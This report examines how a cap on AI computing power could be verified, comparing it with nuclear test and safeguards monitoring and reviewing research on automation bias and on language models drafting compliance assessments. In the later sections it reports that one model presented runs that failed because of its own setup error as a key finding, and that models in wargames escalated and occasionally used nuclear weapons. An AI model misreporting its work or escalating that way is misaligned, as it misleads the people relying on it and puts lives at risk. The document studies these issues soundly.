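On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He alleged that China had hidden it by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its test-ban obligations. In 2019 the State Department had expressed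 only "concerns" about Chinese activities, and its 2020 report noted that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said the same day that the organization had found no event consistent with a nuclear explosion on the date of the alleged test. On February 11 a Chinese spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the country would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement immediately before making the accusation.

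On February 17, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave details of the alleged test. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT, which Yeaw traced to the Lop Nur test site, around 450 miles away. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes Yeaw as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. In another statement that day, Floyd said that the network had detected two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO's coordinates for them are nearly 60 kilometers apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so Floyd said that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

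The two CTBTO statements are compatible, since a signal can be real and still too weak to identify. But a reader who saw only the headlines might have thought the organization first denied there was any event and then admitted there were two.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found the signal independently but said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. That pattern can point to an explosion, but an earthquake can also produce it, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found the satellite images inconclusive.

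Kitov tried a more sensitive method, which looks for weak signals that resemble those of known past events. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists one event in the region around Lop Nur between June 21 and June 23. It occurred an hour and twenty minutes after the disputed signal and was too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. For the same region and dates, the more sensitive method found 30 events, which analysts have not reviewed. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggested to Kitov that most were blasts at mines and other industrial activity. Looking for weaker signals made a hidden test easier to find, but it also produced many more events to rule out.

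Seismologists can do much better with larger events. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined a magnitude 4.8 event that might have looked alarming because it was close to China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The paper found that the event's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past Chinese tests.

The alleged decoupling makes the 2020 event particularly hard to resolve. A 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a cavity in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne test would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. Decoupling is physically possible, but alleging it means that a weak signal no longer counts in China's favor. Officials can read a weak signal as a concealed test, and a strong one would also have suggested a test. An accusation of hiding compute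 could work the same way if officials took a building's lack of visible cooling as a sign of disguise.

An inspection might have helped in 2020, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force. The United States is now trying to get better at detecting such tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the country set off conventional explosives in a tunnel on September 30, 2026, to imitate a decoupled nuclear explosion. The experiment may make the next weak signal easier to interpret.

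### How the IAEA sets a false-alarm rate

The International Atomic Energy Agency decides in advance how often it will accept a false alarm about missing nuclear material. Its inspectors check a plant's records and measurements for each accounting period and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero at a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. The agency therefore sets a threshold. Its safeguards glossary defines the false-alarm probability as the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has diverted any, and gives the usual value as 5% or less.

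Suppose a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reference figure for measurement uncertainty at such plants is 1%, or 80 kilograms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% false-alarm probability puts the alarm threshold at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kilograms of missing plutonium, which is about 16 times the 8 kilograms the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

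| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

An annual balance would therefore be almost useless for detecting the theft of enough material for one bomb. Lowering the threshold to 8 kilograms would not solve the problem, because a plant from which nothing had been taken would then set off an alarm 46% of the time. Inspectors need better measurements, more frequent balances, and evidence from other sources such as seals and cameras.

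Large discrepancies can occur even when no one has diverted material. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant over about 25 years, around 3% of the total. Officials later attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the incoming fuel contained. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diverting it.

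An agreed false-alarm rate makes such patience easier to defend, because everyone knows beforehand that about five in every 100 balances will look suspicious even when nothing has been diverted. Chip accounting has no such agreed rate yet. Epoch AI's "Other" category covers millions of H100-equivalents, and nobody has established how large an unexplained remainder would be normal.

The agency must also review pictures from many cameras at nuclear facilities. Conventional review software picks out frames in which part of the scene has changed, and an inspector checks whether, for example, someone has moved a container of used fuel. Allison and Herzog (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the IAEA is adding machine learning to its monitoring and that automated image and video analysis can flag anomalies. They give no error rates, and public descriptions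 of such software tend to cover what it should do rather than how often it is wrong. Allison and Herzog also warn that promising programs may go unused for years because of validation rules, commercial secrecy and bureaucratic inertia.

Even a very good program for reviewing camera footage would be of limited use in finding covert compute. IAEA cameras film rooms in declared facilities, where inspectors know what normally happens and can check in person. The agency has a weaker record with undeclared sites, and its inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the stronger inspection system that followed, but that system depends partly on tips from national intelligence agencies about where to look.

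### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Inspectors did settle one suspicion that had come largely from satellite images. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had spotted thousands of workers digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, about 40 kilometers from the Yongbyon nuclear center. The agencies suspected it would hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Either would have broken a 1994 agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program.

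North Korea denied it and at first asked for $300 million to allow a visit. The two governments reached a deal in March 1999, and an American team went in that May. It found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a plutonium reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and that its layout was poorly suited to either. A second team visited in May 2000 and found nothing new.

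The visit worked because the suspicion was about something large that would have left traces. But it came nine months after the news report, and 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁷ operations in roughly that time. The United States also promised a lot of food aid, though it denied that this was payment.

Clearing Kumchang-ri did not rule out a secret nuclear program elsewhere in North Korea. In 2002 the US government accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The analysts who had worried about a hidden program were partly right, but they had picked the wrong site and the wrong technology. Monitors of AI computing power who found an innocent explanation for one flagged building would likewise learn little about the rest of the country.

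### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. Khrushchev offered three visits and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not seismological findings. The Soviet side also worried about spying. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests.

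Science could not settle the argument, as an invented example shows. Suppose monitors recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, five of which were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 20% chance of reaching the site of at least one test, and seven visits a 42% chance. Good seismologists could raise both figures by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But no calculation could show whether a 20% chance was enough to deter a cheater, or whether raising it to 42% was worth four more visits by foreign inspectors. Washington itself had asked for 20 inspections in 1960.

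Opponents of an agreement can also exploit uncertainty. Daley notes that decoupling was a real problem in the test ban debates, but how much it mattered in practice depended on assumptions about geology and engineering. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and what a state would risk if caught. A compute cap would invite the same argument about clusters hidden in factories, and better software would not end it, because every detector misses clusters below some size.

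### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear explosion produces signals that few lawful activities produce. If the explosion is large enough, its seismic waves differ recognizably from an earthquake's. It also produces radioactive gases, which a mining blast doesn't, and these may leak out and drift to a sensor. Factories that make medical isotopes release some of the same xenon gases, so the CTBTO has to allow for them, but those factories are few and their locations are known.

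A covert data center has no such signature, and it might differ from a lawful one only in that its government did not declare it. In the test-ban disputes, better sensors could at least have shown whether there had been an explosion, and a nuclear explosion anywhere would have been a violation. Even a perfect sensor pointed at a data center would not show whether the owner had to declare it or what the chips were computing.

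Compute monitors would have a clear advantage over seismic monitors because a data center usually stays where it is for years, so they can photograph it again, ask about it, or send someone to visit. A tremor is over in seconds, and nobody can go back and record the 2020 event with more stations. But while inspectors at Kumchang-ri only had to see that the tunnels were empty, inspectors at a data center would need to examine the chips and perhaps the work running on them, which a company or an army may have good reasons to keep secret.

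Daley draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, so states could count them by satellite. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain many unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, partly because peaceful and weapons fermenters are so hard to tell apart and partly because of politics. Daley places AI compute between silos and biological weapons, because a large cluster is as conspicuous as heavy industry but may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs at once.

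## Do analysts and officials defer to machine alerts?

People sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice when they could have spotted the error, and sometimes ignore advice that was right. In one experiment, young adults who could check the answer still followed an algorithm's wrong advice about 18% of the time. Test-ban analysts delete about half of the events their software reports, which shows that people can also get used to overruling a machine. Analysts at an agency monitoring a compute cap would see every alert and might get used to dismissing them, while the agency's leaders would see only a few and might defer to them.

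### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst reports a refrigerated warehouse as a data center because the software flagged it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst scrolls past an image of a hidden data center because there was no alert.

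Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it is better than a person's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that found false alarms to be a common cause of distrust. Axelsson feared that security officers would get used to ignoring alarms because most had been false, a habit known as alarm fatigue.

A search for covert compute would encourage both alarm fatigue and errors of omission. In the earlier example of a million sites, nearly all the alerts were false and the unflagged sites were very probably all innocent, so analysts would learn to expect false alerts and to assume that unflagged sites are innocent. That assumption could be dangerous if a violator had designed a site to evade the software, because nearly all of the analysts' experience would come from buildings that nobody had tried to hide.

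### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the recommendation was right.

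Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted the first answer about half the time, so people switched to the advised answer in at most about 46% of disagreements.

How often people followed the algorithm depended partly on how much they knew about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after its advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and the percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure the algorithm's influence rather than how often it misled people.

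Some of this deference was probably sensible. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after the algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

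People followed a fully tested human adviser slightly more often than a fully tested algorithm, but they preferred an algorithm to a human when the adviser was still in testing. People might therefore trust an unproven data center detector more than an inexperienced analyst, even though nobody knows the detector's error rate.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were compared with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, because participants in those rounds could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%.

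Those percentages are low partly because they also count the rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the cadets followed that advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both rates are about twice the earlier figures, and the gap between the groups is still large.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and describes this as algorithm aversion. These figures are probably much too high, because the paper seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant's first answer. The algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should have been about 1,560 easier rounds with its advice in the public sample and about 520 among the cadets, and the paper counts nearly the same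 numbers, 1,592 and 516. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm agreed would therefore count as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, and the experiment provides little evidence of how many cadets actually distrusted the algorithm.

The result for wrong advice is more convincing, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with the public's 52%. The statistical adjustment should account for some of that gap, but not necessarily all. Also, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

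The cadets did respond well to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had finished testing as when told that it had not, while the young members of the public hardly made this distinction. A monitoring agency would want its analysts to give more weight to more reliable detectors, but it would first have to measure the detectors' error rates and share them with the analysts.

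### When people can't check the answer

Deference was greater in an experiment where participants couldn't look at the evidence again. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of eight images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. It told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know its answers were random.

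When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. When it agreed, they nearly always kept their answer and became more confident, by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement gave them no information. An analyst who half suspects a building because of its large chillers might likewise become more confident when the software flags it for the same reason.

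In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 experiment, participants studied the results of a scan and picked out a terrorist from a group of people. Without AI advice, almost nobody chose person C. Among participants who heard that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, and some wrote that they did so because artificial intelligence doesn't make mistakes. Fewer people would probably write that today, after several years of using chatbots.

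People may leave a machine's errors uncorrected even when they can fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favorably. An analyst might need hours to establish that a flagged building is a cold store, which is far more effort than correcting a label takes.

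### Professionals in a simulated crisis

Most of these participants had no experience of security work, but Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, put national security professionals through a simulated crisis. When they saw AI tools shaping important events, they became wary and less willing to act assertively. They did not become cautious in this way when there was no AI or when it gave human analysts limited help. The caution also disappeared among people who believed that AI could fully replace their profession, and education did less to make that group choose prudently.

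The VCU Wilder School, the Virginia Commonwealth University school of government where Whyte works, says the sample was almost 700 American and European professionals, though the paper's abstract mentions only the United States. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so they can't be compared with the percentages from the aircraft experiments. A later study by Whyte supports the same conclusion. The school says that in two simulations, military and policy professionals hesitated and asked for more intelligence when an AI had the authority to make decisions, but behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis when the AI was only an aid.

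Software that searched for data centers would normally be an aid, so Whyte's results give little reason to expect officials to be especially careful with its alerts. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes another of Whyte's experiments, which used a conflict in cyberspace. Participants were averse to the algorithm unless they thought people were involved in the process, although the information was the same either way. A minister might similarly trust an alert more because an analyst had passed it on, even if the analyst had added nothing to it.

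### The Patriot batteries

An organization can also build deference into its procedures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot air defense system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify and fire at a target without a human command, but the two services have used them quite differently.

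During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The system mistook the first, a British jet returning to its base in Kuwait, for an enemy missile, according to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*. About ten days later, another battery made a similar mistake with an American plane.

The Army's guidance at the time made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Its training emphasized rote drills over judgment, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the battery was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to approve the shot, and someone approved it based on the machine's wrong identification. The crew had formal control over the weapon but did not provide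 an independent check.

Training was only part of the cause. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a series of human and machine failures and criticized the system's displays, software and operating rules. Even a better-trained crew would still have seen the wrong identification on the screen.

The Navy has encouraged its crews to be more skeptical of their machines. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, even when AEGIS could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might malfunction. But this skepticism did not necessarily mean caution about firing, since the same manual told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it did not send the correct electronic reply and time was short.

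In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian ships and had received warnings of an attack. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, although the crew may have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it.

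A few accidents can't show which service had the safer approach, since the Army and Navy faced different threats and both systems have had long periods of successful use. But the Patriot case shows that a reasonable rule for an urgent threat can lead to accidents when the machine misidentifies the target. Automatic engagement made sense against a real ballistic missile, but the crews needed to question whether the target was one.

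A monitoring agency could make the same mistake if its procedures told analysts to report any building with a score above 0.9 as a "probable" data center. Analysts who followed that rule would pass on the software's errors even if they doubted the score. An agency would be most tempted to adopt such a rule under a low cap, because a violator might need only three days to exceed it.

### What would be different in treaty monitoring

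In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. In monitoring, an analyst would usually look at a building only after the software had flagged it. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research that found asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, so these experiments may understate how often analysts would accept a wrong alert. An agency could have analysts judge buildings first, for example by giving them a mix of flagged and unflagged buildings without telling them which were which.

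The aircraft task also took seconds, while analysts might have hours or weeks. Extra time should reduce errors if analysts can use it to obtain electricity records or a better image. It would help less if all the available evidence fitted both an AI data center and a cryptocurrency mine. Even after a week on such a case, an analyst might still have to rely on the software's score, much as people in the robot experiment relied on the robot when their memory failed.

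Another difference is how often the machine is right. The advice in the experiments was correct half the time, and participants had only ten or so rounds to form an opinion of it. A monitoring analyst might see hundreds of false alerts in a row. The experiments therefore probably overstate how readily an experienced analyst would believe an alert, and they don't test alarm fatigue.

Better software would reduce that fatigue but could make people less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an agency improved its detector until nine out of ten alerts were correct, analysts might stop checking carefully for the false one. There would be far fewer false alerts, but each might be more likely to reach a minister.

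Professional analysts might defer to machines less than most experimental subjects do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. But these experts came from other fields, such as medicine. Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, while monitors might never learn whether a building they cleared held AI chips.

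The research closest to treaty monitoring comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center that studies how people use algorithms to check nuclear facilities. In *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, participants did a nuclear safeguards task and a general visual search with simulated machine assistance that was sometimes inaccurate. The effects of the assistance differed between the two tasks, so results from aircraft pictures may not apply to images of data centers.

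Doing without software to avoid this problem is probably not an option. Nuclear inspectors already have more potentially relevant data than they could review without algorithms, according to Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*. Software also doesn't have to be excellent to be worth using. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) point out that even modestly accurate models have improved the combined performance of people and machines.

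Errors of omission are harder to judge because the West Point study could not measure them. Participants always received advice before they could change an answer, so nobody could miss something because the algorithm did not flag it. In monitoring, the agency would also find these errors harder to notice. If analysts mistake a cold store for a data center, inspectors may visit it and discover the error, but if analysts overlook a hidden data center, the agency may never find out.

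Finally, a judgment about compliance would pass through many people, any of whom might catch a mistake. This is an advantage over an aircraft crew with seconds to decide, but only if the later readers examine the evidence for themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how a faulty accounting system in Britain led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Officials had far more time than a Patriot crew, but they accepted the computer's figures despite substantial evidence of errors, and in effect believed that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

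### Tired analysts and trusting leaders

One person can trust a machine too much and ignore its warnings at the same time. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver evidently trusted the car to steer, but was watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel. In an organization, some people could easily trust a machine too much while others ignore its warnings.

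Suppose again that the software produces 1,000 false alerts and flags all five covert sites. Tired analysts give each alert a few minutes. They dismiss 98% of the false ones, but also two of the real sites. These invented numbers show how different the same software could look to analysts, who see every alert, and to officials, who see only the alerts that analysts pass on.

| | False alerts | Covert sites | Share correct |
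|---|---|---|---|
| What analysts receive | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| What analysts dismiss | 980 | 2 | 0.2% |
| What leaders receive | 20 | 3 | 13% |

The leaders receive 23 reports, perhaps two a month, each with a satellite image and an analyst's assessment. They never see the 980 mistakes. Twenty of the 23 reports would be wrong, but a minister could reasonably assume that each was probably right because it had survived so much sorting.

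The remaining false alarms would also be unusually convincing, because even a tired analyst could dismiss most warehouses, leaving mainly cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers. If the analysts had no time to study the images and just passed on the alerts with the highest scores, their selection would add almost nothing to the software's scores, but the minister might still read it as an expert's opinion.

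Secrecy could add to this deference. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* summarizes an experiment by Pedersen and Jansen in which intelligence students and professionals gave secret information more weight than information from open sources. The difference disappeared on simpler problems, but judging whether a building violates a treaty is unlikely to be simple. If ministers have the same habit, they may find an alert more believable in a classified briefing than in a newspaper.

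Small details of office procedure could determine whether analysts forward too many alerts or dismiss too many. If they have to write a page to dismiss an alert but can forward it with one click, they will probably forward too many, and if the requirements are reversed, they will probably dismiss too many. Accountability matters too, because an analyst who dismisses an alert leaves a record that investigators could find if the alert later proved correct. After one missed violation, analysts who had been ignoring alerts might start forwarding nearly all of them.

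None of the experiments followed an alert from an analyst to a minister, so this account is partly guesswork. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that experiments with whole teams could test how an organization's procedures affect trust in algorithms. Leaders might also be more skeptical than the example assumes, particularly if a false alarm had embarrassed them before. Research cited by Horowitz and Kahn finds that people tend to lose trust in a system after seeing it fail, even if it is usually reliable. A minister who had publicly accused another country over what turned out to be a cold store might refuse to believe the next report, even if it were correct.

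## How reliable are language models that write the assessment?

Analysts would probably not write every compliance report themselves. A language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT and Claude, could read the evidence and draft the report. The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as professionals. But models still make mistakes in office work that a careful employee would catch. They can also be inconsistent. In a 2026 test of arms-control advice, models were asked each question five times and gave the same answer every time for only 65% of the questions.

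### From a score to a judgment

Developers can run an image detector on thousands of labeled pictures and count its errors. A language model is harder to test because it would receive a file of mixed evidence, perhaps containing the detector's score, a year of electricity readings, customs records and a planning document for a refrigerated warehouse. It would have to identify conflicts between the records, compare possible explanations and write a judgment such as "probably an undeclared AI data center (70%)". Models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same file can produce a different judgment the next time.

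The hardest part is comparing explanations. Suppose 100 flagged buildings have heavy cooling equipment, and the file for one shows that its electricity use barely changes between winter and summer. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Buildings out of 100 | Chance of such steady use | Buildings that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert AI data center | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Cryptocurrency mine | 20 | 90% | 18 |
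| Ordinary data center | 29 | 90% | 26.1 |
| Cold store | 50 | 20% | 10 |

Of the 55 buildings that would show these electricity readings, only 0.9 are covert data centers, so the probability of a covert data center is less than 2%. A draft could still truthfully call the readings "consistent with" one. The readings are good evidence against a cold store, but they don't help distinguish an AI data center from a mine. A model can easily do this arithmetic if someone supplies the numbers. In a real case nobody knows the numbers in the first column, so the model either estimates them or, worse, leaves them out.

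### Forecasting contests

The best evidence that AI can make this kind of judgment well comes from forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares bots with professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

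Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than any of the 274 bots, even though the luckiest of so many bots should have done unusually well. The bots' success also depended on choosing good bots. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a similar result for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters are usually specialized systems from startups, with general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. An agency that pasted a file into a chatbot might therefore get a somewhat worse judgment than these results suggest.

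It is unclear how much of this skill would carry over to judging compliance. A state with a hidden data center would try to mislead forecasters, and the truth might never come out. Neither problem arises with a typical contest question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Officials would also need conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one event is if another happens, and which come first on Alexander's list of open problems. For example, officials might want to know whether the other government would admit inspectors if they made their suspicion public.

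Nobody can check whether a model's stated confidence is right without knowing the correct answers. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a calibrated model can still be useless for telling true alerts from false ones. In the earlier worldwide search, with 1,000 false alerts and five true ones, a model that gave every alert a 0.5% chance of being true would be almost perfectly calibrated.

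The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the alert was true, 0 if it was false), so a lower score is better. Suppose two other models pick out the same 25 alerts, which include all five covert sites, and assign the rest a probability of zero. The table shows the total of the squared differences, which ranks the models in the same order as the average.

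| Model's answer | Total squared difference |
|---|---|
| 0.5% for every alert | 5.0 |
| 90% for the 25 alerts, 0% for the rest | 16.3 |
| 20% for the 25 alerts, 0% for the rest | 4.0 |

The last two models would be equally useful to an analyst deciding which sites to examine next, but very different for a minister. The overconfident model would rate all 25 sites as almost certainly covert, although 20 are innocent. It also scores worse than the model that learned nothing from the files.

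### Epoch's test of office work

Writing an assessment also involves choosing what to look up, noticing when a method has failed and deciding what matters. Epoch AI, whose data center research appeared in earlier sections, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff listed what they would expect of a human employee and scored each result by the share of those requirements it met.

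Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some requirements are much easier than others and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgment.

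One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be particularly dangerous in a compliance assessment. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A model investigating a suspicious building could similarly search only the last six months of customs data, find no record of servers that arrived a year ago, and report the missing paperwork as a sign of concealment.

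Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, probably the task closest to treaty monitoring. However, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. When a building has been flagged, the first plausible explanation is likely to be the one that caused the alert.

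These weaknesses may not last. Fable's average rose by 17 points between versions, and Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But an agency would have to use the models available when it received the alert. Even a model that met Epoch's standard on public sites might do worse if a government had arranged the evidence to mislead it.

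### From wargames to arms control

Most tests of language models on nuclear policy have been about crises rather than compliance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier work. In a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated conflicts among invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

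Newer models are not necessarily peaceful. In a 2026 simulation by Kenneth Payne, models led opposing states through a nuclear crisis. Under pressure they scaled back their violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew. Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI found more restraint when models answered single questions. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, though models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

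Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, 25 of them on arms control. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, and the researchers put different countries in the role of the state seeking advice. They asked eight models every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In one arms-control scenario, the model has to recommend whether a nuclear power should join a treaty banning nuclear tests. Health and environmental activists are pressing the country to join, but its weapons officials warn that this could slow the development of its arsenal.

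The table shows the results for arms control.

| Model | Declined to cooperate | Same answer all five times | Chose the option listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 75% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 57% | 52% |
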